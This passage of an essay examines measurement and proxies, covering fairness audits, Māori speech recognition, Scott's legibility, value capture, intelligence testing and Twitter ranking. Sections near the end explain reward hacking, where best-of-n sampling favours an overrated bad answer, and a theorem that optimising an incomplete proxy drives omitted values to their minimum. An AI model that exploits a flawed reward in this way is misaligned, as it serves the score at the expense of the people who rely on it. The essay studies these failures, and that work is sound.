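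All three companies from the first audit improved, and the two newly audited companies did about as badly as those three had at the start. This is good evidence that the publicity mattered, although the companies were not chosen at random. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general facial recognition software and Amazon suspended police use of its own. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature that guessed gender. Removing the feature addresses a problem that greater accuracy could not, because software that can only answer "male" or "female" is wrong about every nonbinary person.

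Testing combinations of attributes becomes less reliable as the groups get smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, so a test on 10,000 people would have about ten in each. If the true error rate for one of those groups is 20 per cent, the auditor will see no errors about one time in nine. Crenshaw noticed a similar problem in court, where judges sometimes allowed only figures about Black women and there were often too few employees to prove anything. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance which combinations matter, and people who have had trouble with a system are a good source of suggestions. The officers who spoke to GAO, for instance, said that the scanner could not properly screen heavy braids, a problem for many Black women that a comparison of men with women could easily miss.

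### From fixing a category to redesigning the system

Costanza-Chock wants to go further than better tests. The essay sets out an approach called design justice, which involves examining how a design distributes benefits and burdens and giving the people it harms a leading part in changing it. The argument is based partly on what those people know. Costanza-Chock writes that most transgender people know the scanners work with two body types, while most other people have no idea. But the people a design harms may need different things. For example, transgender passengers might gain from a wider choice of officer, while wheelchair users already wait too long for an officer of the same gender, their representatives told GAO.

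In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, called problems like this "wicked". A chess puzzle is "tame" because everyone agrees on what counts as a solution and can tell when they have found it. A wicked problem has no agreed definition, since each way of describing it favours a certain remedy. It also has no natural stopping point, and every attempt at a solution affects people and changes the situation.

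Airport screening is partly what Rittel and Webber call a wicked problem. Engineers can work on false alarms, and they appear to have halved them, but this does not help if the problem is that the state sorts people into two sexes. Rittel and Webber's idea is useful against anyone who treats the first description of a problem as the only one, but it can also become an excuse for not fixing what can be fixed. The false alarms were a fairly tame part of the problem, and reducing them spared a great many people a search.

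Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, is meant to bring such disagreements into the engineering process. Designers work out which values are at stake, study the people affected, and examine how technical choices support or hinder those values, going back and forth between the three. They also consider indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it. In the earlier library example, these would include Somali authors whose books the assistant never recommends.

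Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that some values, such as privacy and autonomy, are universal, although cultures express them differently. One society might protect privacy with walls and another with a custom of looking away. Alan Borning and Michael Muller objected in 2012 that a standard list of values could lead designers to find their own concerns wherever they looked. They proposed presenting such lists as the work of particular people in a particular place. Their advice is sensible even if Friedman and Kahn are right, because a value that everybody shares in the abstract gives an engineer little guidance on what to build. A list of twelve values is pluralist in Isaiah Berlin's sense, but all twelve could come from one culture.

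Arturo Escobar, a Colombian anthropologist, thinks the differences go deeper than values. In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), he takes up the Zapatista movement's call for "a world where many worlds fit". A mining company may see a river as a resource while a village sees it as a relative, so they disagree about what the river is before they discuss how much it is worth. Escobar wants communities to design their own tools and institutions to fit their own understanding. This works best where communities can act separately. People from different worlds still need some common rules, because everyone who flies from Detroit has to go through the same checkpoint, and a mine upstream affects the village whatever the village believes.

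Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *Ontologies in Design*. They define an ontology as a set of assumptions about what exists and what people can think or talk about. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then asked again after saying they were from Iran, again in Persian, and again after saying that everything in the world is connected. They describe the results as "eerily similar", with symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk and no visible roots. They object that the model treats a tree as a separate object, when a botanist might picture it exchanging nutrients with fungi and other trees. This differs from an objection about values, which might be that the model ignores Iranian landscapes or needlework.

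The four pictures came from one model, since superseded, so they only illustrate the problem, and Haghighi and colleagues present their exercises as a kind of thought experiment. Most people who ask for a tree probably want the part above ground, and anyone who wants roots can ask for them. The point is stronger when people don't know what to ask for. Someone who consults a chatbot about grief may get advice for an individual and never learn that other traditions treat healing as something a community does together. In another exercise, with four chatbots, Haghighi and colleagues found that such alternatives stayed mostly hidden even when the training data included them. If that holds for newer models, collecting more varied data won't be enough to bring these alternatives to users' attention.

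### A speech recogniser for Māori

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community building its own system. It had been archiving broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990 and wanted software to transcribe them. Such software learns from recordings with matching transcripts, and very few of these existed in Māori.

The station started with its elders, but they could not supply enough speech, so it ran a public campaign. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. This produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Mahelona and Jones (2020) say in *Indigenous ASR* that this was enough to build the first speech recogniser for Māori.

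The contributors gave their recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, which allows Te Hiku Media to use the data only for the benefit of Māori people. Te Hiku's software documentation, *Papa Reo API*, applies the same principle to customers, who remain guardians of the recordings they submit. The licence binds only those who accept it. In 2023 members of Te Hiku's team objected that OpenAI had trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on Māori recordings without disclosing where they came from.

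Te Hiku judges its software partly by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the team adopted a newer type of model.

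They also describe a model that they held back even though its error rate had improved. Earlier versions tended to lose text when a second person started speaking, and the new one mostly fixed this. But the language specialists noticed that it no longer handled a feature of the local dialect. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Previous models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

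An average can hide a failure like this. Suppose northern speech supplies a tenth of the words in a test. If its error rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent while the rate for all other speech falls from 10 to 8, the overall rate still improves, from 10 to 9.7 per cent. This is another case of compensability, in which gains for most speakers offset a loss for a few. The team accepted a different fault, a confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical. But it treated the dialect as non-negotiable, and wrote that a lower error rate "is not more important than the language community".

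The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had taught the model to write "h" wherever the sound occurred. The team added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between the two languages. Addressing the specialists' objection this way took some time, but it restored the dialect and lowered the error rate further. Te Hiku used a single number throughout, and gave people who knew the language the authority to overrule it.

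An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives the system's current accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Scoop (2024) published the 92 per cent figure in September 2024, so it is probably not a new measurement. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop that global companies have a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation. Testing every system on the same recordings, including northern ones, would provide better evidence than either side's own figures.

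The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) tries to draw more general guidance from work of this kind. It came out of two workshops held in Honolulu in 2019, with participants from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. Its editor, Jason Edward Lewis, had also co-written *Making Kin with the Machines*. The paper proposes that designers begin with the needs of a particular place, respect communities' control of their data, and take responsibility for the whole life of the hardware, from mining to disposal. It also includes a prototype app that recognises objects in pictures and gives their Hawaiian names. The contributors stress that they do not share a single view. Their guidelines are a good starting point for a conversation with a community, but they leave open what a designer should do when two communities want different things from one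 system.

### Who pays, and who decides?

Designing for people outside the usual categories costs money, but sometimes very little per person. TSA screened over 1.5 million passengers a day in 2021, so the $18.6 million for the new scanner software comes to about three cents per passenger screened that year. The software also benefited passengers who fit the old categories, because most false alarms involve them.

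Language tools cost more per speaker when a language has few speakers. The New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million in 2019 for Papa Reo, a seven-year project to develop language tools, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. The 2023 census counted roughly 214,000 speakers of Māori, so that is about NZ$60 per speaker. For a language with 5,000 speakers, the same sum would be NZ$2,600 per speaker. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains that Papa Reo is meant to lower this cost by letting smaller Indigenous communities build on a shared platform. These communities can share the software, but each still has to find its own speakers and recordings.

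The money may also run out. The Spinoff reported that in 2026 the network of tribal radio stations, which Jones chairs, was considering legal action over a possible loss of government funding. Large companies have steadier budgets and far more users. In July 2026 Google announced better pronunciation of Māori place names in Google Maps, developed with the public body responsible for the language (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Drivers benefit from hearing a town's name said properly, whoever owns the software. But Google can drop the feature when it likes, whereas Te Hiku's community has a say in what its station does next.

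It is often unclear who speaks for a community. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes and insists on their dialect, which might not be the first priority of a learner in Wellington. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, addresses this by giving each group its own system. His team built a synthetic voice with a tribal dialect and told 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025) that each tribe could provide its own. Keegan is discussing the voice's future with its speaker's three tribes because he thinks they, not the university, should be its guardians. For now the voice depends on a year of computing power that a Wellington company donated. Separate systems avoid the need for one spokesperson, but they multiply the costs and would not help at an airport, where everyone has to use the same system.

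Consultation can also fail to change a decision. TSA holds quarterly meetings with a coalition of more than 400 organisations. Of the seven that GAO interviewed, three called the relevant offices receptive, and four said that TSA had made no meaningful changes in response to their long-standing concerns. New scanner software later addressed one of those concerns. The rules on pat-downs then moved in the opposite direction after a presidential order, and the coalition had no power to prevent it. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation without such power as a form of tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they had planned.

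Arnstein's remedy was to share control, and Te Hiku's language specialists have a veto over their software. A passenger veto is harder to justify at a checkpoint, where a missed weapon would endanger everyone on the plane. Passenger groups could still make binding decisions on narrower matters, such as which alarm rates TSA must publish or how a passenger chooses the officer who searches them.

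## What does social theory say about making different things comparable?

At Te Hiku Media, people who knew the Māori language could set aside the error rate. Social theorists have mostly studied larger organisations, where the people who read a number may know little else about what it describes. Much of this work is about commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a common quantity so that people can compare them. Critics of commensuration argue that it can change both the things people measure and the people who use the measure.

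### Counting timber

The political scientist James C. Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) takes its model case from the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The rulers wanted a steady income from wood, so their foresters sorted trees into five size classes and estimated the timber in each by treating a trunk as a cone. By this method, a tree 30 metres tall and half a metre across at the base would hold about two cubic metres. The foresters counted the trees in a sample area, assumed a rate of growth, and worked out how much they could cut each year without running down the stock.

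The calculation left out the leaves that villagers fed to their animals, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and nearly all the other plants and wildlife. Counting did not itself harm the forest, but the foresters then replanted it to make it easier to count and manage, using straight rows of Norway spruce or Scots pine of the same age. According to Scott, the new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, and then growth fell steeply. Disease and storms did more damage in the uniform stands, and clearing the undergrowth had removed much of the life that renewed the soil.

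Scott calls what the foresters wanted legibility. A forest or a population is legible when an outsider can identify, count and manage what is in it. Scott calls the forestry story a parable, and it is better as an illustration than as proof. He links the decline to *Waldsterben*, or forest death. Germans mostly associate that word with the alarm over air pollution in the 1980s, which had little to do with how anyone counted trees. The delay in the story is more convincing, because a forester who planted spruce in 1800 would have died long before problems appeared in the second crop.

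Officials who simplify also tend to lose what Scott calls *metis*, Greek for the practical knowledge gained only through experience. One of his examples is the advice that Native Americans reportedly gave European settlers, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might say May 20 instead, which would be too early on a cold hillside and needlessly late in a warm valley, whereas the leaves grow according to local conditions. Science can express such knowledge in general terms, but the result may be useless to a farmer. The mathematician Adolphe Quetelet worked out that lilacs in Brussels bloom when the squares of the mean daily temperatures since the last frost add up to 4,264, which takes about 43 days at 10°C or 30 days at 12°C.

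Formal rules often depend on metis that they leave out. Workers can nearly halt a factory by following every regulation exactly, because the work normally relies on unwritten shortcuts. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argues that simplification led to disasters such as the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms only when combined with planners' extreme confidence in their designs, a state prepared to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

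### Choosing a common unit

In 1998, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described how commensuration, the measurement of different things in a common unit, turns differences of kind into differences of amount. This saves attention, since an official comparing two proposals can ignore everything except their totals. It also gives power to whoever picks the unit, because people whose reasons aren't expressed in that unit must translate them or see them left out.

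Whether land is divided fairly can depend on the unit used to measure it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) takes the example of the hide, an old English unit, from the historian Theodore Porter. A hide was the amount of land that would support a family, so its size varied with the soil. Suppose a family needs 60 acres in a river valley and 240 on a moor. If a king gives one soldier 120 acres in the valley and another 120 acres on the moor, the first can feed two families and the second only half of one. Granting the land in hides would be fairer, but only people who know the land can say how big a hide is, and the king's clerks cannot check whether those people are favouring their friends.

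Some people refuse to value certain things in any common unit, as many parents would if someone offered to buy their child. In the 1970s the US government planned the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, and offered to buy the land. Most of the Yavapai people who voted on the sale rejected it. Espeland, who studied the dispute, argued that the land was part of how they understood themselves, so putting any price on it would misrepresent it.

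Refusing a price can also be a bargaining tactic, and it does not remove the need to choose between a dam and people's homes. But the government could make that choice without a price, since people can often rank two options that can't be measured in the same unit. It abandoned the dam in 1981. A price would have hidden the most important fact about the Yavapai's position, that more money would not have changed it.

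### Numbers in place of trust

Porter argues that experts often turn to strict numerical rules, despite what numbers leave out, because they lack other people's trust. In *the greatest number*, a Triple Canopy interview, he says that many accountants and public engineers would have preferred to use their judgement and make exceptions, but lacked the credibility to do so.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which assessed plans for dams and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority early in the twentieth century, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railways began to challenge the figures. These opponents had good reason to fight over the rules for counting benefits. Suppose a dam costs $10 million, prevents $6 million of flood damage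 and adds $3 million to the value of crops. It passes a cost-benefit test only if the rules also allow $2 million for boating and fishing.

Government agencies fought over them too. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which was responsible for irrigation, produced rival analyses that suited their own missions, as Jerome Ravetz recounts in *In Numbers We Trust*, his review of Porter's work for *Issues in Science and Technology*. These conflicts led to ever more detailed rules of calculation. The rules made it harder for an official to invent a convenient figure, but if a rule is flawed, two officials who follow it will make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence that they followed the procedure than that the dam is worth building.

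Victorian actuaries in Britain had enough standing to avoid such rules. They persuaded the government to rely on their judgement and on private understandings with insurance firms, partly by warning that too much openness would alarm the public. Ravetz sees the weakness of this British style in the later mad cow disease epidemic, when complacent officials failed to create a database of affected herds. Trusted experts can adapt to unusual cases, but outsiders may not discover their errors until after those errors have caused harm.

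### When people adopt the measure

The actuaries and engineers used numbers to persuade others. Nguyen is more concerned with people who come to want whatever the number measures, which he calls value capture. It happens in three steps:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified version of some value, usually as a number.
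3. They adopt that version without adapting it, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report, which Espeland studied with the sociologist Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research or service to poor communities, and choosing between them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The rankings relied heavily on entering students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most moved away from such missions. Many applicants began to assume that they should aim for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

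Only some of the applicants clearly fit the definition. A dean who chases the rankings to save the school's budget may have the same values as before. An applicant who uses the rankings because employers do doesn't fit it either, and it is hard to tell these applicants from the rest. Espeland and Sauder relied partly on online discussions, which probably attract people who worry about rankings. The old way of choosing also had a drawback that Nguyen doesn't discuss, since it favoured applicants whose families already knew which schools were good.

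The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a somewhat better example for distinguishing capture from incentives. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments became deeply invested in their rank although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Prestige is still an incentive, however. The index's creators published it with a long report explaining that it was a gross simplification, but most people ignored the report, so warnings about a measure's limits evidently do little to stop people from caring about it.

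Value capture differs from gaming a measure, the subject of Goodhart's law, because it changes what people want. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which was a good guide to size until peasants began building homes with fewer openings to lower their tax. Presumably they still wanted daylight. Someone whose values have been captured by a step counter keeps walking even when it hurts their knees, because they now want a higher step count.

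Nguyen thinks value capture does harm because people live better with values that they have adjusted to their own circumstances. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable trying to advance through the standard grades of difficulty, but enjoyed it again after aiming to move elegantly instead. Nguyen accepts that other climbers thrive on the grades, and that people may knowingly choose a simple target because it motivates them. Nguyen judges such choices by whether people still step back from time to time and ask if the target serves what they care about.

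This argument works best for hobbies and careers, where people mostly bear the results of their own choices. It is less persuasive when someone's subtle values affect other people. An employer who looks for "a good fit" may just be hiring people like himself, and a fixed test could improve his decisions because he can't adjust it.

### Intelligence tests and social rank

Intelligence tests have both challenged and reinforced judgements of this kind. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) traces the idea that superior minds should rule back to Aristotle, who used it to defend slavery and the rule of men over women. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans gave more weight to piety and birth. Colonisers then revived the idea to justify taking other people's land. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton tried to show that mental ability was inherited,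 and coined the word "eugenics" for the project of breeding better people.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special education, and did not intend it for fine rankings. Lewis Terman, an American psychologist and eugenicist, published an expanded version in 1916 and expected it to reveal large racial differences. During the First World War, the US Army tested 1.75 million people. Carl Brigham, who later created the SAT, a university entrance test, used the results to rank what he called the Nordic race above southern Europeans and Black Americans. He eventually admitted that his analysis was baseless.

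By then the tests had affected people's lives. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had called feeble-minded after a Binet test gave her a mental age of nine. The tests' effect on immigration is less certain. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. But when Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the records of Congress, they reported in a 1983 paper that legislators had paid the tests hardly any attention before passing the main law in 1924. Herrnstein was a prominent defender of intelligence testing, but the scarcity of references to the tests in the records is still evidence that Congress had other motives.

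The best-known critic of this history is the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he argued that scientists had treated intelligence as one thing in the head, given each person a number for it, and used the numbers to argue that oppressed groups deserved their position. Gould's most famous evidence concerned Samuel Morton, who measured the volume of human skulls in the 1830s and 1840s, first with seed and later with lead shot. Switching to shot raised Morton's average for African skulls by 5.4 cubic inches, but for European skulls by only 1.8. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed more loosely into African skulls.

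In 2011 six anthropologists reported remeasuring about 300 of the skulls and finding Morton's figures for shot largely accurate. The philosopher Michael Weisberg objected that this did not answer Gould, who had suspected the seed measurements. In 2018 the anthropologist Paul Wolff Mitchell examined Morton's own records of the seed measurements and found no sign of bias, only an imprecise method. Gould was therefore probably wrong about how Morton went wrong. But Mitchell also pointed out that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had collected similar data and used them to argue against slavery, so Morton's racism affected his conclusions even if it did not bias his measurements.

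This history is a good reason to ask what someone wants an intelligence score for. It doesn't show that the scores are meaningless, and Cave takes no position on the science, including the statistical case for a general factor. He argues that the history still influences how people talk about AI. For example, he criticises a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists for calling everything civilisation offers a product of human intelligence. Even Galton thought achievement also needed zeal and hard work. Cave also suggests that people fear superintelligent machines partly because they have long associated intelligence with the right to dominate. That may explain some of the fear, but whether such machines would be dangerous depends on their abilities and goals.

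### What standard measures make possible

Scott himself gives one of the best arguments for standard measures. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. This works well for residents, but several nearby towns also have a Durham Road. An injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher may wait a long time. If the driver used the state's name, Route 77, the dispatcher would know which road it was, and that could save the driver's life.

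Standard rules can also protect people from their neighbours. Porter told Triple Canopy that welfare that depends on officials' own sense of who is in need is especially bad for people whom others see as different. Voter registration in the American South was an extreme case of such discretion. Local registrars decided who had passed a literacy test, and in Mississippi fewer than 7 per cent of eligible Black adults had registered by the mid-1960s. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied a crude numerical rule, suspending such tests wherever they had been in use and fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in 1964. By 1967 about 60 per cent of eligible Black adults in Mississippi had registered. The rule was only partly responsible, because the Act also sent in federal examiners, but it meant that the government did not have to prove each registrar's bad faith.

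Even intelligence tests can reveal people whom local judgement has missed. A large school district in Florida relied on parents and teachers to suggest children for its gifted programme until 2005, when it began to screen every second-grade child with a test. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano found that the share of Black children who qualified rose by 80 per cent and the share of Hispanic children by 130 per cent. The minimum standard had not changed, so teachers had been overlooking many qualified children despite knowing them personally.

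The economist Brad DeLong thinks Scott makes too little of such failures. In a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, he describes the sixth-century Roman Empire, where great landowners hired soldiers away from the emperor Justinian to intimidate their tenants. One tenant, Anoup, whose cattle had died, begged his landlord for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor's ignorance of conditions on the estates did not make Anoup any freer. Better records might not have helped Anoup much either, because his landlord also ran Justinian's bureaucracy.

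Local knowledge can also be mistaken. Doctors had bled patients for centuries and believed from experience that it worked. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared 77 people with pneumonia and found that 44 per cent of those bled in the first four days died, against 25 per cent of those bled later. The sample was small and the first group may have been sicker, so the figures don't prove that early bleeding killed anyone, but they were very hard to reconcile with the great benefits doctors claimed for bleeding.

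Scott admits that farmers who experiment without controls can draw false conclusions, and that practical knowledge often goes along with domination and exclusion. He also says that public health and poor relief need legible populations. He therefore doesn't reject measurement, but his critics are right that his choice of cases makes officials look worse, and villagers wiser, than a broader selection would.

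### Measurement or control?

Some of these problems would remain even if the people affected controlled the measure. In a lightly fictionalised example from Nguyen, humanities staff at a university tried to defend their departments by agreeing to aim for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted more creative work, but nobody could find a way to track it across departments and over the years. The staff left it out because a large group needs goals that all its members can understand and check. Scott's point about metis is similar, since a democratic forestry office would also struggle to put the squirrel's ear rule into a national plan.

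Nguyen proposes setting different values at different levels, as a federal country does with laws. A precise, shared target makes sense for vaccination or carbon emissions, where people gain a great deal by acting together. There is much less to gain from making everyone pursue fitness in the same way.

Other problems depend mainly on who controls the measure. In 1941 the statistical office in Amsterdam made a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Scott observes that the same information could have helped someone feed them, but the Nazi occupiers wanted to deport them. The history of intelligence testing is largely an example of this too, because Binet, Terman and the Florida school district used similar tests for very different ends. Porter's *Our touching faith in numbers* gives a simpler example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Donald Trump realised that less testing would produce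 fewer recorded cases. The person in charge could change the total without changing the definition of a case.

Commensuration raises both kinds of problem, since any common unit leaves something out and whoever chooses the unit decides what to leave out. In 2022, the data scientists Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky made a related argument about AI, that the faults of metrics are a fundamental challenge for the field because most current methods work by optimising a metric. They recommended using several metrics together with qualitative accounts, which would help with what a single number omits. They also recommended outside audits and a role for the people a system affects. Without those, a company could adopt several metrics and still choose all of them itself.

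## What happens to the values that a measure leaves out?

Leaving a value out of a measure does not always harm that value. A library that counts only loans can still serve its Somali readers well, as long as nobody tries very hard to raise the number of loans. Whether the omitted values suffer depends largely on how hard people or software try to improve the measure, and on whether those values compete with it for resources.

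### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." A thorough search for high scores is enough to cause this, because some high scores come from errors in the measure. It can happen even if nobody cheats or comes to want the number for its own sake, as in value capture.

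*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a question, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third only 2 per cent. The reward depends partly on quality and partly on something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. The third answer has so much of the irrelevant feature that it earns the highest reward. Of the two common answers, the better one earns more, so the reward would look reliable in most tests.

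Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one draw, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the good answer is now usually chosen over the mediocre one. With a hundred, the rare bad answer appears 87 per cent of the time and always gets the highest reward when it does, so average quality falls to 0.47. The reward function hasn't changed, but more draws make it more likely that the bad answer it overrates will appear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in real systems. Strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the data behind the reward, and superficial signs of quality can dominate the scores of these outputs.

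### A theorem about omitted attributes

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it covers and still do harm through what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- More of any attribute is better for the person.
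- The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, and rises with each attribute it includes.
- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

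The final state could still be better than the starting point. The second result gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to end badly, eventually leaving the person at or below any chosen level of value u, however low. The first is that the possible states worth at least u always form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee fails without the first condition, and that diminishing returns are one common reason for that condition to hold.

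The theorem does not depend on value pluralism, because true value is a single number in the model and the attributes could all be sources of happiness.

### The library's nine units

Suppose the library has nine units of effort to divide among loans, the range of books people read, and readers of minority languages. True value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit in one area adds less than the one before. The assistant's proxy is the same sum without the square root for readers of minority languages.

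| Loans | Range | Minority-language readers | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value also rises up to (3, 3, 3), the best possible division, then falls until the library is worse off than at the start.

The early gains are misleading because they are real. The library started out putting more effort into minority-language readers than its other goals justified, so moving effort away from them was an improvement. Managers who ran a pilot over the first three rows would see the proxy and true value rise together. They would have good evidence that the proxy had worked so far, but almost none about what would happen next, because nothing in the proxy marks the turning point. A library that began at (3, 3,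 3) would have had no early gains.

With square roots, the damage is limited because the other two areas still add up to 4.24 even if minority-language readers contribute nothing. Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms removes that limit. Value is then 1.95 at the start and 3.30 at (3, 3, 3), but it drops to 1.35 at (4.4, 4.4, 0.2) and −0.91 at (4.49, 4.49, 0.02). Each time the assistant halves what remains for these readers, value falls by nearly 0.7, so value has no lower limit.

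Choosing between the two formulas means judging whether more of one value can make up for the loss of another. With square roots, enough loans can make up for the complete loss of a service. With logarithms, no number of loans can, just as high scores can't make up for a zero in a geometric mean. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who starved because no amount of gold could replace food. Square roots seem more reasonable for a library, unless some of its readers can't get the lost service elsewhere.

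In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about AI systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe becomes likely only when the system is extremely competent. They acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that developers could usually fix the objective. The theorem is therefore a warning about systems that optimise much more strongly than a library assistant would.

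### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A social media feed fits the first three assumptions fairly well. Space at the top is limited, so moving one post up pushes another down, and platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what this kind of ranking left out on Twitter (now X).

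The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether the tweet was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Since people choose whom to follow, the comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices.

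The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
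| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Engagement partly worked as a proxy for what people wanted, but it failed on politics. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those the engagement ranking selected to those they would have seen in chronological order. The political tweets it selected were much angrier, and users wanted them less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the site for longer, so it succeeded by the company's measure.

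Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking, which kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people said they wanted therefore protected one omitted value, a calmer feed, but somewhat reduced another, contact with people who disagree. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided most of that reduction.

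The audit covers one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is good evidence of what the ranking selected and how people reacted to each tweet, but it offers little evidence of whether those reactions last.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to find the same values in posts. Users' own values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

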